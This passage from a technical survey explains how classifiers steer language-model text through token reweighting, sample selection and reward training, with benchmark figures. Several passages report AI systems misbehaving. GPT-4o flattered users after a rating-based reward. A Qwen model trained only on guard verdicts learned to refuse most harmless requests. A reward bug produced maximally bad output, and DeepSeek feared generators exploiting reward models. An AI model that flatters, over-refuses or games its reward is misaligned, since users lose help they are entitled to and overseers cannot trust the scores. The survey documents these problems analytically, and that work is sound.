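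Taking a ratio also removes much of what the two classes share. All the training texts are reviews, so both codes make "cinematic" likely. The word therefore gets a class probability near one half, and GeDi barely changes its likelihood. Generating directly from the class-conditional model doesn't remove these shared features. When Krause and colleagues used that model to continue the openings of novels, readers thought that 61% of the samples resembled film reviews, compared with below 5% when the same model steered GPT-2 through GeDi.

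The formula works poorly on long texts because it barely distinguishes between possible next tokens. Suppose that each of the first 100 tokens was 1.1 times as likely under the positive code. The odds are then $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800 to 1. A next token that doubles these odds gives a class probability of 0.99996, and one that halves them gives 0.99985. GeDi therefore raises each text probability to the power $1/t$ before taking the ratio, which changes the two values to 0.525 and 0.522. It then raises the class probability to a power $\omega$ greater than 1, which widens the gap, and removes some of the tokens with the lowest class probabilities. These changes are heuristics, and the result is no longer an exact expected verdict for any set of texts.

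GPT-2 XL took 0.060 seconds per token without steering, 0.095 under GeDi with a scorer of 345 million parameters, and 3.116 under PPLM. On 50 openings from books, with each method always choosing the most likely token, readers rated the positivity of text steered towards it at 3.73 out of 5 for GeDi and 3.70 for PPLM, compared with 3.16 for GPT-2 alone. GeDi's advantage over PPLM was clearer when steering towards negativity, where its text scored 2.15 and PPLM's scored 2.57. Krause and colleagues also collected 100 prompts that tend to provoke toxic replies. Readers judged 49% of GPT-2's sampled continuations toxic, 30% of PPLM's and 16% of GeDi's, with almost no difference in fluency.

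DExperts makes a useful contrast because it also uses two models but never computes a class probability. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on text with the desired attribute (the expert) and another on text with the opposite attribute (the anti-expert). They then added the difference between the two models' logits to the generator's own:

$$\tilde{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^{+} - z_t^{-})\big) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left(\frac{p^{+}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p^{-}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

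By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is the factor by which the new token multiplies the odds that the text is positive, so DExperts resembles steering with log odds. At $\alpha = 2$, the setting for toxicity, a token 100 times as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert has its weight multiplied by 10,000. The sampler limits this effect. Before steering, it keeps only the generator's most likely tokens, which together make up 90% of the probability, and steering cannot bring back the others.

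In the test with 10,000 harmless prompts described earlier, PPLM left the share of prompts with a toxic continuation almost unchanged, at 51.8%. GeDi reduced it to 21.7%, and DExperts, with its largest experts, to 12.8%. Perplexity was 60.03 for GeDi and 32.41 for DExperts. DExperts matched GeDi after three minutes of fine-tuning on about 650 toxic comments. The toxicity scores came from Perspective, a closed-source classifier that researchers query over the internet. Human readers found a smaller difference in the same direction. They rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 in only 10% more comparisons than they rated it more toxic.

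### A small scorer with a memory

Reward-Augmented Decoding, or RAD, returns to a single scorer that examines each candidate. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to predict a text's label, a number between 0 and 1, from every prefix. The loss for a text of $l$ tokens with label $\hat r$ is a weighted average of squared errors:

$$L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t - \hat r)^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t}$$

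Later prefixes get more weight because they contain more of the text. The average label minimizes squared error, so $r_t$ approximates an expected verdict, as in FUDGE.

GPT-2 reads in one direction, which means that adding a token does not change what the network has computed for earlier ones. RAD can therefore store those results and process only the new token for each candidate. At the hundredth token, comparing 20 candidates takes 20 new token computations instead of about 2,000. RAD then adds the scores $\rho_t$ of the $k$ most likely tokens to their logits, multiplied by a steering strength $\lambda$:

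$$\mathrm{softmax}(z_t + \lambda \rho_t)$$

This is simple and easy to adjust, but it does not quite match the general formula for $q^*$. With $r(x)$ as the score and $\lambda = 1/\beta$, the exact factor for a token is the average of $e^{\lambda r(x)}$ over all endings. RAD instead averages the score first and then exponentiates. Suppose one token leads to a text that scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while another always leads to a score of 0.6. At $\lambda = 10$, RAD gives the second token 2.7 times the weight of the first, but the exact formula gives the first token 27 times the weight of the second. RAD therefore tends to prefer safe continuations. GeDi's exponent $\omega$ creates a similar mismatch, because raising an average to a power generally gives a different result from averaging the powers.

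Deng and Raffel estimate that RAD with 20 candidates multiplies the computation per token by 3.4 when the generator is GPT-2 Large. The corresponding figures are 1.9 for GeDi and 3.0 for DExperts. With a generator of 65 billion parameters and the same small scorers, all three add 3% or less. (Their figure for PPLM, 4.0, allows for only one gradient update per token. The timings by Krause and colleagues put it at 52.)

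In the toxicity test, RAD at $\lambda = 100$ produced a toxic continuation for 0.5% of prompts, compared with 2.1% for DExperts and 25.7% for GPT-2 alone. These rates cannot be compared with those from 2021 because Perspective changes over time. Deng and Raffel therefore rescored the older methods' output, which halved the measured rate for unsteered GPT-2.

### One call for the whole vocabulary

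RAD still processes $k$ tokens at each step. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, reduced this to one with a low-rank autoregressive reward model, or ARM, which they also call RAD-Q. The scorer reads only the existing text $x$ and turns it into a vector $h(x)$. Each vocabulary token $v$ already has a vector $e(v)$, so simple multiplications give every score:

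$$\hat r(v \mid x) = \langle h(x), w \rangle + \langle h(x), W e(v) \rangle$$

The first term is a baseline for the text so far, and the second is the change that token $v$ would make. Training fits the vector $w$ and matrix $W$ along with the scorer.

The design that gives ARM this saving also makes it less flexible than RAD. The scores can be laid out in a table with a row for every possible opening and a column for every token. RAD can fill in this table almost freely, but every row of ARM's table is a blend of the same patterns, and there can be no more patterns than there are numbers in $h(x)$ (768 for GPT-2 Small). Some rules need more patterns than that. Troshin and colleagues give the example of a list of permitted and forbidden pairs of first name and surname, where each surname's score depends on exactly which first name came before it. On artificial data of this kind with 1,024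 names, RAD learned the scores almost perfectly, but ARM could not.

Controlling sentiment and toxicity does not seem to require that flexibility. Troshin and colleagues found that the table of scores RAD had learned already had a rank below ARM's limit. When they trained an ARM to imitate those scores, it closely matched RAD's balance of toxicity and fluency and did slightly better on sentiment. Training ARM directly on the labels worked a little less well, perhaps because the same short opening appears with many conflicting labels, which RAD has already averaged.

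Several of these methods were tested on the same sentiment task, in which GPT-2 Large continues openings taken from web pages. A ready-made DistilBERT classifier labelled the continuations as positive or negative. Without steering, GPT-2's continuations were positive half the time for the neutral openings and almost never for the negative ones.

| Method | Extra work per token | Positive after neutral openings | Positive after negative openings | Perplexity |
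|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | None | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| PPLM | 3 to 10 gradient updates | 52.7% | 8.7% | 142.1 |
| GeDi | Two runs of a class-conditional model | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.4 |
| DExperts (large) | Two runs of fine-tuned models | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 |
| RAD ($k = 20$, $\lambda = 50$) | 20 tokens through a small scorer | 96.3% | 51.2% | 21.8 |
| ARM ($k = 20$, $\lambda = 50$) | One token through a small scorer | 97.4% | 49.8% | 18.0 |

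The perplexity column favours RAD and ARM because they sampled from only 20 candidates per step, while the first four rows, which come from Liu and colleagues, used the wider 90% rule. In the toxicity test, raising the number of candidates from 20 to 50 increased RAD's perplexity from 12.5 to 16.9 even at its weakest setting. For a fairer comparison, Troshin and colleagues generated new text with DExperts using 20 candidates, and ARM still balanced toxicity and fluency better than DExperts did.

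The sentiment scores also warrant some caution. The judge was trained on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences that was also part of RAD's training data. The judge wasn't used for steering, but it may make some of the same mistakes as the scorer.

### Learning from the generator's own endings

Except in two of FUDGE's experiments, these scorers learned from texts that the steered generator did not write. CriticControl, introduced in *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022), trains its scorer on the generator's own texts. GPT-2 completed many prompts, and an ordinary whole-text classifier scored the results. A second network, the critic, learned to predict that final score from the text up to each token. The training rule, borrowed from reinforcement learning, moves the critic's prediction at each token towards its predictions at later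 tokens, and the last prediction towards the actual score.

If $V(x_{\le t})$ is the critic's prediction, CriticControl multiplies a token's probability by the improvement it brings:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) = \frac{V(x_{\le t})}{V(x_{<t})}\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

This is the Bayes formula from the start of the section with its denominator written out. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it would cancel if the method rescored the whole vocabulary. But CriticControl rescores only the ten most likely tokens, and the denominator keeps them on the same scale as the other tokens.

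In principle, the critic learns the average score of the endings its generator would write. But Kim and colleagues flattened GPT-2's probabilities during training to show the critic more varied texts, so it learned from endings more random than those GPT-2 normally writes.

Given openings from film reviews, CriticControl raised the share of positive texts from 57% to 90%, while GeDi reached 84%. CriticControl's perplexity was 12.97, compared with 38.94 for GeDi. But the classifier that judged the texts and the one used to train the critic were both DistilBERT models fine-tuned on IMDb reviews, and may well be the same model. Human readers rated CriticControl and GeDi equally positive overall, preferring each in 35% of comparisons, but found CriticControl more fluent. In the toxicity test, CriticControl produced a toxic continuation for 8.1% of prompts, compared with the 12.8% that Liu and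 colleagues had reported for DExperts. It sampled from ten candidates in that test, which probably explains part of its low perplexity of 17.02.

The most recent of these methods, TRACE, approximates the generator instead of the verdict. Weng and colleagues first train a hidden Markov model to imitate the generator. Such a model moves at random between a fixed number of hidden states and emits one token from each. Its predictions are much cruder than the generator's, but everything that matters for the rest of the text is contained in the current state. This makes it possible to add up all the endings exactly, provided that the classifier is simple enough. TRACE uses one that assigns each vocabulary token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights:

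$$p(a \mid x) = \prod_i w(x_i)$$

Let $E_t(z)$ be the expected product of the weights still to come when the model is in state $z$ after token $t$. At the end of the text it is 1, and each earlier value follows from the next one:

$$E_t(z) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z) \left(\sum_v p(v \mid z')\, w(v)\right) E_{t+1}(z')$$

These values do not depend on what the generator has written, so TRACE computes them once and stores them. During generation it only has to track how likely each hidden state is.

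The result is exact for the hidden Markov model and approximate for the real generator. Weng and colleagues report that generation with GPT-2 Large and Gemma 2B takes about 1.1 times as long per token as usual, and that the output is less toxic than with methods that use neural classifiers, such as GeDi and FUDGE. They also added 76 fictional or personal styles, fitting each in about three seconds. The method's weakness is its classifier, which gives "bad" the same weight in every context and so cannot represent "not bad". Each extra token can only lower the product, so the classifier suits attributes defined by an absence, such as freedom from insults, better than ones that a single phrase can establish.

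### Choosing among finished texts

Instead of predicting the classifier's verdict on an unfinished text, one can let the generator finish and then run an ordinary classifier on the result. The simplest version, rejection sampling, keeps each text with probability $p(a \mid x)$ and discards it otherwise. The probability of generating a text and keeping it is $p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$, so the kept texts follow $p(x \mid a)$ exactly. Any kind of classifier can be used. Each kept text requires $1/p(a)$ attempts on average, which is two if half of the generator's texts are positive and a thousand if one in a thousand is.

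Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ texts from the generator, with $n$ fixed in advance, and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a classifier's probability and its log odds select the same text, even though they give very different results in the formula for $q^*$. The selection can make a text at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the generator alone.

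The distance from the base generator also has a simple formula. Let $u$ be the fraction of the generator's texts that score lower than a given one. For a random text, $u$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the winner of $n$ it has density $n u^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ texts could be the winner and the other $n - 1$ must all score lower. Selection looks at nothing except this rank, so the KL divergence for the whole text is

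$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Sixteen samples give 1.84 nats and a thousand give 5.91. Each doubling adds only about 0.7 nats once $n$ is large, so reaching 10 nats would take roughly 60,000 samples. Best-of-$n$ therefore steers only mildly unless $n$ is very large.

The formula assumes that no two texts tie. If some do, it gives an upper limit. The invented soup generator can produce only three texts. In 16 attempts, it produces "was wonderful" at least once 97% of the time, and the divergence is 1.45 nats.

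Selection can only choose among the texts the generator produces. If a fraction $f$ of them have the attribute, the chance of finding at least one among $n$ samples is $1 - (1-f)^n$. For $f$ = 0.1%, that is 1.6% with 16 samples and 63% with a thousand. The classifier's mistakes also do more harm when the attribute is rare. Suppose it accepts every text with the attribute and 1% of the others. At $f$ = 0.1%, about ten of every eleven texts it accepts lack the attribute, and taking more samples does not improve that ratio.

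### Selecting one phrase at a time

Landsman, Chen and Zaidi (2022), in *BEAMR*, moved the selection inside the text. Their method asks the generator for several short continuations, a few tokens each, using a version of beam search that favours variety. (Beam search keeps a small set of the most likely partial texts and extends them in parallel.) A classifier scores each continuation, BEAMR samples one of them and appends it, and the cycle starts again. If $\ell_k$ is the generator's log-probability for continuation $k$ and $d_k$ is the log of the classifier's probability for the desired class, the sampling weights are

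$$\tilde p_k = \mathrm{softmax}(\ell_k + s_k), \qquad s_k = \left(1 + d_k + \big|\min_j d_j\big|\right)^{\gamma}$$

The added terms make the lowest $s_k$ equal to 1, and $\gamma$ sets the steering strength. The classifier receives ordinary text, so unlike FUDGE's classifier, it doesn't have to use the same tokens as the generator. It still has to score fragments, so it has a milder version of the problem with unfinished text.

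BEAMR worked well for steering text towards positivity after neutral openings: 95.3% of its texts were positive, against 94.8% for DExperts, and their perplexity was 19.6 against 47.6. It was less successful at making text negative after openings that strongly suggest something positive, where 72.9% of texts remained positive, against 38.4% for DExperts. Readers also found the text from GeDi and DExperts more negative than BEAMR's, but found BEAMR's more fluent. Landsman and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 rarely produces negative wording after such openings, whereas DExperts has an expert model that supplies it.

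BEAMR nevertheless did better than selection among finished texts could have. GPT-2 wrote 25 continuations of each of these positive openings, and the judge rated every one positive. Choosing the best of those 25 would have produced no negative texts, while choosing phrase by phrase produced negative texts 27% of the time. Each slightly gloomier phrase presumably makes further gloomy phrases more likely, so the effects of small selections add up.

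To test their explanation, Landsman and colleagues kept the same selection procedure but replaced GPT-2 with the negative expert from DExperts, a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on negative reviews. The share of positive texts fell from 72.9% to 28.4%, below that of DExperts itself, and perplexity rose from 23.5 to 53.3.

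## Training the generator with the classifier's score as reward

The negative expert in Landsman and colleagues' last test wrote gloomy text unaided because fine-tuning on negative reviews had changed its parameters. Training with a classifier's scores can change a generator's parameters in a similar way, without a set of suitable example texts. The generator writes a text, the classifier scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make texts like the high-scoring ones more likely. After training, the generator can be used without the classifier.

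### A rehearsal with Amazon reviews

Ziegler and colleagues wanted to train GPT-2 on human preferences, which are expensive to collect and which nobody can write down as a formula. They therefore first tested their method with a reward they knew exactly, in the "mock sentiment" experiment. The reward was the log odds from a six-layer transformer classifier trained to separate positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The generator was a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that they had already fine-tuned on a collection of books. Given an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book, it generated 24 more. The classifier then scored the excerpt and the continuation together.

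Reinforcement learning needs no gradient from the classifier. It estimates the direction of improvement from $n$ sampled texts instead:

$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(R(x_i) - b\big)\, \nabla \log q(x_i), \qquad R(x) = r(x) - \beta \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Here $b$ is the predicted reward. Texts whose reward exceeds $b$ become more likely, and the rest become less likely. The average of $R$ over the generator's texts equals $J$ from the general formula, so with enough training the procedure should approach $q^*$. The algorithm used, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), also limits how much one batch of texts can change the generator. Without the KL term in $R$, GPT-2 ended up generating gibberish.

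Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose the divergence they wanted and let $\beta$ adjust itself:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

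This rule gradually raises $\beta$ when the generator has drifted further than the target and lowers it when the generator has drifted less. If the target is 10 nats and the generator has drifted to 11, the error is 0.1 and $\beta$ rises by 1%. Clipping limits each change to 2%, so doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 updates.

The rehearsal was also meant to show how many human judgements the real experiment would need. A simulated reader always chose the continuation with the highest classifier score, and a reward model learned from those choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, a generator trained with this reward model scored nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's log odds.

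### How much reward each nat buys

Ziegler and colleagues knew the reward, so they could compare their trained generators with the optimum, $q^*$. They estimated the reward of $q^*$ by drawing many continuations from the base generator, weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$, and taking the weighted average of the scores. Repeating this for many values of $\beta$ gives a curve of the highest achievable reward at each KL divergence.

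The slope of that curve is $\beta$. Since $q^*$ maximises $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, a tiny step along the curve leaves this combination unchanged, which gives $d\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \beta\, d\mathrm{KL}$. Moving further from the base generator requires a smaller $\beta$, so each additional nat adds less reward than the one before. If the base generator's scores followed a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain in expected reward would be $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, and going from 2 nats to 8 would only double it.

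The generators trained on two million continuations, the number used in the main experiments, fell well short of this curve. Longer training closed most of the gap. A generator could therefore be 8 nats from its starting point and get a lower reward than the formula allows at that distance, because PPO had not run for long enough.

The comparison stops beyond a certain divergence because estimating the optimum would take too many samples. At 10 nats, even a sample of 22,000 texts from the base generator might contain only one that is typical of $q^*$. The trained generators' rewards kept rising in this region, while their text became less natural. The curve doesn't show this decline because its vertical axis is the classifier's score.

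### What readers preferred

In the real experiment, people read an excerpt and four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one. A reward model learned from 5,000 of these choices. The 774-million-parameter GPT-2 was then trained with the model's scores as reward, with $\beta$ adjusted to hold the divergence at 10 nats. Three labellers then compared the outputs for each of 1,024 excerpts. The majority preferred this generator to plain GPT-2 for 88% of the excerpts and to the generator trained with the Amazon classifier for 77%.

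Training with the classifier's score probably made GPT-2 more positive, though much less than training on 5,000 human choices did. Ziegler and colleagues report no direct comparison between the classifier-trained generator and plain GPT-2. But readers preferred the generator trained on human choices to plain GPT-2 by 88 to 12, and to the classifier-trained generator by 77 to 23. Under the preference model that reward training usually assumes, those odds give a rough estimate that readers would have chosen the classifier-trained generator over plain GPT-2 in 69% of contexts.

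The printed samples suggest why. Product reviewers usually say whether they liked something, whereas a happy scene in a novel need not contain any verdict. After an excerpt in which a woman rises "as calmly as possible" before a man named Gunnar, the classifier-trained generator continued with "I love this. I love this whole room." For an anecdote about a local politician, it produced "I thought it was a great story". In both cases, fictional characters talk like reviewers. The generator trained on human choices also relied on a shortcut, but its shortcut was to make characters smile, which suits fiction better. Seven of its nine printed continuations mention a smile, compared with two of the nine from the classifier-trained generator and none from plain GPT-2.

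Nine samples are weak evidence, and the comparison was not quite fair. Scale AI supplied both the training choices and the labellers who judged the final texts, a kind of evaluation that Ziegler and colleagues themselves call "perilous". They instructed labellers to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative. The Amazon classifier had not been trained on these rules. The 77% therefore reflects both its difficulty classifying fiction and a difference in what the two rewards were supposed to measure.

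Still, the amount of human data was small, and adding more made no visible difference. Training on 20,000 human choices gave better results than training on 5,000 in only 52% of contexts. A few thousand judgements on the generator's own output may therefore be more useful than all the labels used to train a ready-made classifier on another kind of text.

### A reversed sign

One run in the same project, which used a reward based on human choices instead of the Amazon classifier, optimised for the opposite of what its designers wanted. A code change had introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing only the reward would normally have produced incoherent text.

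The account makes sense if "the reward" means the whole of $R$, penalty included. Negating $R$ gives $-r(x) + \beta \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$, which favours text that the base generator would almost never write. Reversing the penalty once more gives

$$-r(x) - \beta \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

whose optimum is $p(x)\,e^{-r(x)/\beta}$ up to a constant. This is the same target as before with the scores turned upside down, and the penalty keeps the text just as close to ordinary language.

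Labellers were told to give sexually explicit text the lowest scores. GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's summary of the project, describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. A perplexity check might well have missed it, since the KL penalty preserves fluency even when the reward is reversed. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving every labeller a way to halt a run, like the cord that lets Toyota workers stop the assembly line.

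### Sorting the samples

PPO usually needs additional networks and careful tuning to stay stable. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, replaced it with sorting and ordinary language-model training. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The generator writes continuations for many prompts, and the classifier scores them.
2. The algorithm adds them to a pool, sorts the pool by score and cuts it into five equal groups.
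3. Each text receives a special token that identifies its group.
4. The generator trains on all five groups, learning to predict each text from its prompt and group token.

The generator always produces new samples and the final output with the best group's token in front of the prompt. The procedure resembles CTRL, except that the control codes stand for score levels and the examples improve from one round to the next. As in best-of-$n$ sampling, only the order of the scores matters.

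For a text $x$ in group $k$, training maximises

$$\log q(x \mid k) - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x_{<t}, k)\big)$$

The base generator $p$ is the first argument of this KL divergence, not the second as in $J$. The penalty is therefore largest where the new generator gives very low probability to a token that $p$ would often produce. Quark's target is no longer exactly $q^*$.

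Imitating the best fifth of the original samples would be a mild change, at most $\log 5$, or 1.6 nats, on average. Most of the effect comes from repeatedly sampling from the updated model and training it again. In the toxicity test on GPT-2 Large, 3.5% of validation prompts led to at least one toxic continuation after full training, compared with 18.3% when Lu and colleagues drew every training sample from the original GPT-2.

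The mediocre and bad groups were useful too. Training on the best group alone reduced the toxic share further, to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the distinct-2 score fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the generator overfitted to a narrow set of top-scoring texts.

On the sentiment task described earlier, Quark made 95.0% of continuations positive after neutral openings and 46.6% after negative ones. PPO reached 94.1% and 43.1%, with slightly higher perplexity. The older methods' perplexities in the same comparison are on a different scale, because Lu and colleagues copied them from Liu and colleagues, who had measured 29.3 for the plain GPT-2 that scores 11.4 here. A more serious problem with the percentages is that the DistilBERT classifier that counted the positive texts had also supplied the reward. Human readers found Quark's text more positive than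 PPO's in only 16% of comparisons, and PPO's more positive in 6%.

### A classifier in the role of the truth

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs neither sampling during training nor a separate reward model. Taking logarithms in the formula for $q^*$ and rearranging gives

$$r(x) = \beta \log \frac{q^*(x)}{p(x)} + \beta \log Z$$

The constant $Z$ is the same for two continuations of one prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between their rewards, which is all that the preference model needs. If $x_w$ is the text that won a comparison and $x_l$ the text that lost, the generator can therefore train directly on the loss

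$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{q(x_w)}{p(x_w)} - \beta \log \frac{q(x_l)}{p(x_l)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

which falls as the winner gains probability relative to the loser.

To test how well this works, Rafailov and colleagues used a task whose true reward they could compute. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on IMDb film reviews and had it continue the openings of other reviews. They used a ready-made sentiment classifier to pick the more positive text of each pair for training, and then to score the results. Across 22 training runs with DPO and rival methods, at different strengths, DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence, even compared with versions of PPO that received the classifier's score directly. Those versions had the true reward, so the difference must come from how well the algorithms optimise it, which fits the gap that Ziegler and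 colleagues saw after two million continuations.

The labels in this test do not quite match the preference model behind the DPO loss. The text with the higher classifier score always wins, so a text at 0.951 beats one at 0.950 every time, whereas under the preference model each would win about half the time. With perfectly consistent labels, the loss can keep falling as the gap between winners and losers widens, so $\beta$ alone no longer determines where training should end. This does not affect the measured rewards and divergences, but they are not evidence that DPO found $q^*$ for the classifier's score.

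*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) reused the design to compare several newer training losses at six values of $\beta$, again with a sentiment classifier as the ground truth. This is a sensible way to compare optimisers, because the classifier is right by definition, but it can't show whether a reader would find the text positive.

Using the same classifier as both reward and judge is harder to defend when testing the text itself. In *Sentiment- and Keyword-Controllable Text Generation in German with Pre-trained Language Models* (2024), Żal, Lu and Gu trained a German GPT-2 on labelled reviews, then ran PPO with a BERT classifier's logits as reward. The share of texts with the requested sentiment rose from 84–87% to 99–100%. They measured this with the same classifier, arguing that the generated texts were new to it. The texts were new,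 but PPO had trained the generator to raise that classifier's score, so near-perfect accuracy was to be expected whether or not readers would agree with the classifier.

### Cost, access and reversibility

Training takes a lot of compute once and adds almost none afterwards, while selection needs extra compute for every text. Rafailov and colleagues consider best-of-$n$ impractical even for moderate $n$ for this reason. A rough estimate shows that the number of texts at which training starts to use less compute overall depends heavily on the steering strength. Ziegler and colleagues' runs generated two million continuations and put each through four rounds of gradient updates. If a round takes as much compute as three forward passes, the whole run takes as much as generating about 26 million continuations. Best-of-16, which steers only mildly, generates 15 extra texts for each one it keeps,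 so training would use less compute only after some 1.7 million texts. Selection needs 60,000 or so samples per text to reach 10 nats, and at that strength training would use less after about 430 texts.

Training the generator is harder to justify when the alternative is token reweighting. Deng and Raffel estimate that reweighting adds very little computation to a large generator, so saving that computation is hardly a reason to train.

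Training requires the most access to the generator, because it changes the model's parameters. Best-of-$n$ needs only finished texts, so it works with a model available only through a company's interface. PPO and Quark need only scores from the classifier, though, so Lu and colleagues could use Perspective, which doesn't provide gradients.

An operator can easily undo steering at generation time by removing the classifier, or reduce it for a single request by lowering the classifier's weight. Training builds the steering strength into the generator, so changing it usually requires another training run. Quark is a partial exception, because its group tokens can still be used to select different score levels after training. Lu and colleagues point out that a developer could delete the tokens for the most toxic groups before releasing a model, which would make toxic text harder to request, though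 the model could still produce it.

A developer who has kept a model's old parameters can restore them. OpenAI did this in spring 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, flatter its users. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought may have contributed to the flattery in combination with the other changes. OpenAI also responded by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts are easy to modify but have less effect than further training.

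Removing a side effect from later models can be much harder. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. The reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so these were about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere.

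The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training the words increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI also found many examples of the words in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and suggests a feedback loop in which one model's rewarded texts become training material for the next. The company withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone identified the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against goblins to its coding tool. If a classifier had steered the text at generation time instead, switching it off would have ended the effect immediately.

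Training for one property can also weaken other kinds of control. Żal and colleagues tried to make their generators include three given nouns by adjusting token probabilities. Without sentiment training, the German GPT-2 included 65% to 75% of the nouns, depending on how it chose tokens, while the trained versions included only 50% to 66%.

### Classifier rewards in 2025 and 2026

Large developers now use such scores for properties that matter more to their products than cheerfulness. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users.

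In published research on safety, the classifier is often a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. *ThinkSafe* (2026) includes a reinforcement-learning setup that compares the guard's probabilities for the words "safe" and "unsafe":

$$r = \frac{p(\text{safe})}{p(\text{safe}) + p(\text{unsafe})}$$

This reward lies between 0 and 1, so in the formula for $q^*$ it can change the relative weight of two texts by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. The log odds in the mock sentiment experiment had no such limit.

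Some setups have no separate classifier. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) has the generator judge its own answers in ten categories of harm, again using the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". An unsafe answer gets a reward of −1, a safe one 1.25, and one that is both safe and friendly 2.5. The higher reward for friendly answers is meant to discourage curt refusals.

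The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of guard models from the Chinese developer Qwen, shows what happens without such an incentive. The generator was Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, and the training prompts were all harmful requests. In one run, the reward was 1 if the guard labelled both the model's written reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A second run used a hybrid reward. It took a helpfulness score from a reward model, but capped it at −10 for unsafe answers and at −5 for refusals. Two judges that had taken no part in training, a much larger Qwen model and a guard model called WildGuard, rated the results. These are the figures without written reasoning:

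| Training reward | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals | Win rate on general requests (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Guard's verdict only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

When the guard's verdict was the only reward, the model learned to refuse nearly everything. The test set held 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of these prompts, the model must have refused at least 64% of the harmless ones, even if it refused every harmful one. Both judges correctly agreed with the guard, since a refusal is safe, but the score did not measure usefulness.

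Later work with the same guard family divides the reward more finely. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives up to 1.5 points for a safe answer to a harmful prompt. For a prompt that merely sounds sensitive, it gives 0.5 for safety and 1 for answering the question, so a needless refusal loses most of the available reward.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, limited the amount of training instead. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose rewards for mathematics and code came from fixed rules, such as checking an answer. For general requests, the rewards came from learned models, including a safety model trained on responses labelled safe or unsafe. The final stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and included general requests and preference-based rewards only in the last 400. DeepSeek found that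 the generator might start to exploit flaws in the reward models if it trained on these rewards for more steps.

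## How strong steering damages the text

DeepSeek's reason for stopping early applies to every method described so far. Strong enough steering will lead the generator to texts that the classifier scores highly but that deserve a low score. *Over-steering* is steering so strong that the text gets worse even though the classifier's score holds or rises. The damage takes several forms that need different checks. For instance, a fluency test will catch nonsense but not flattery.
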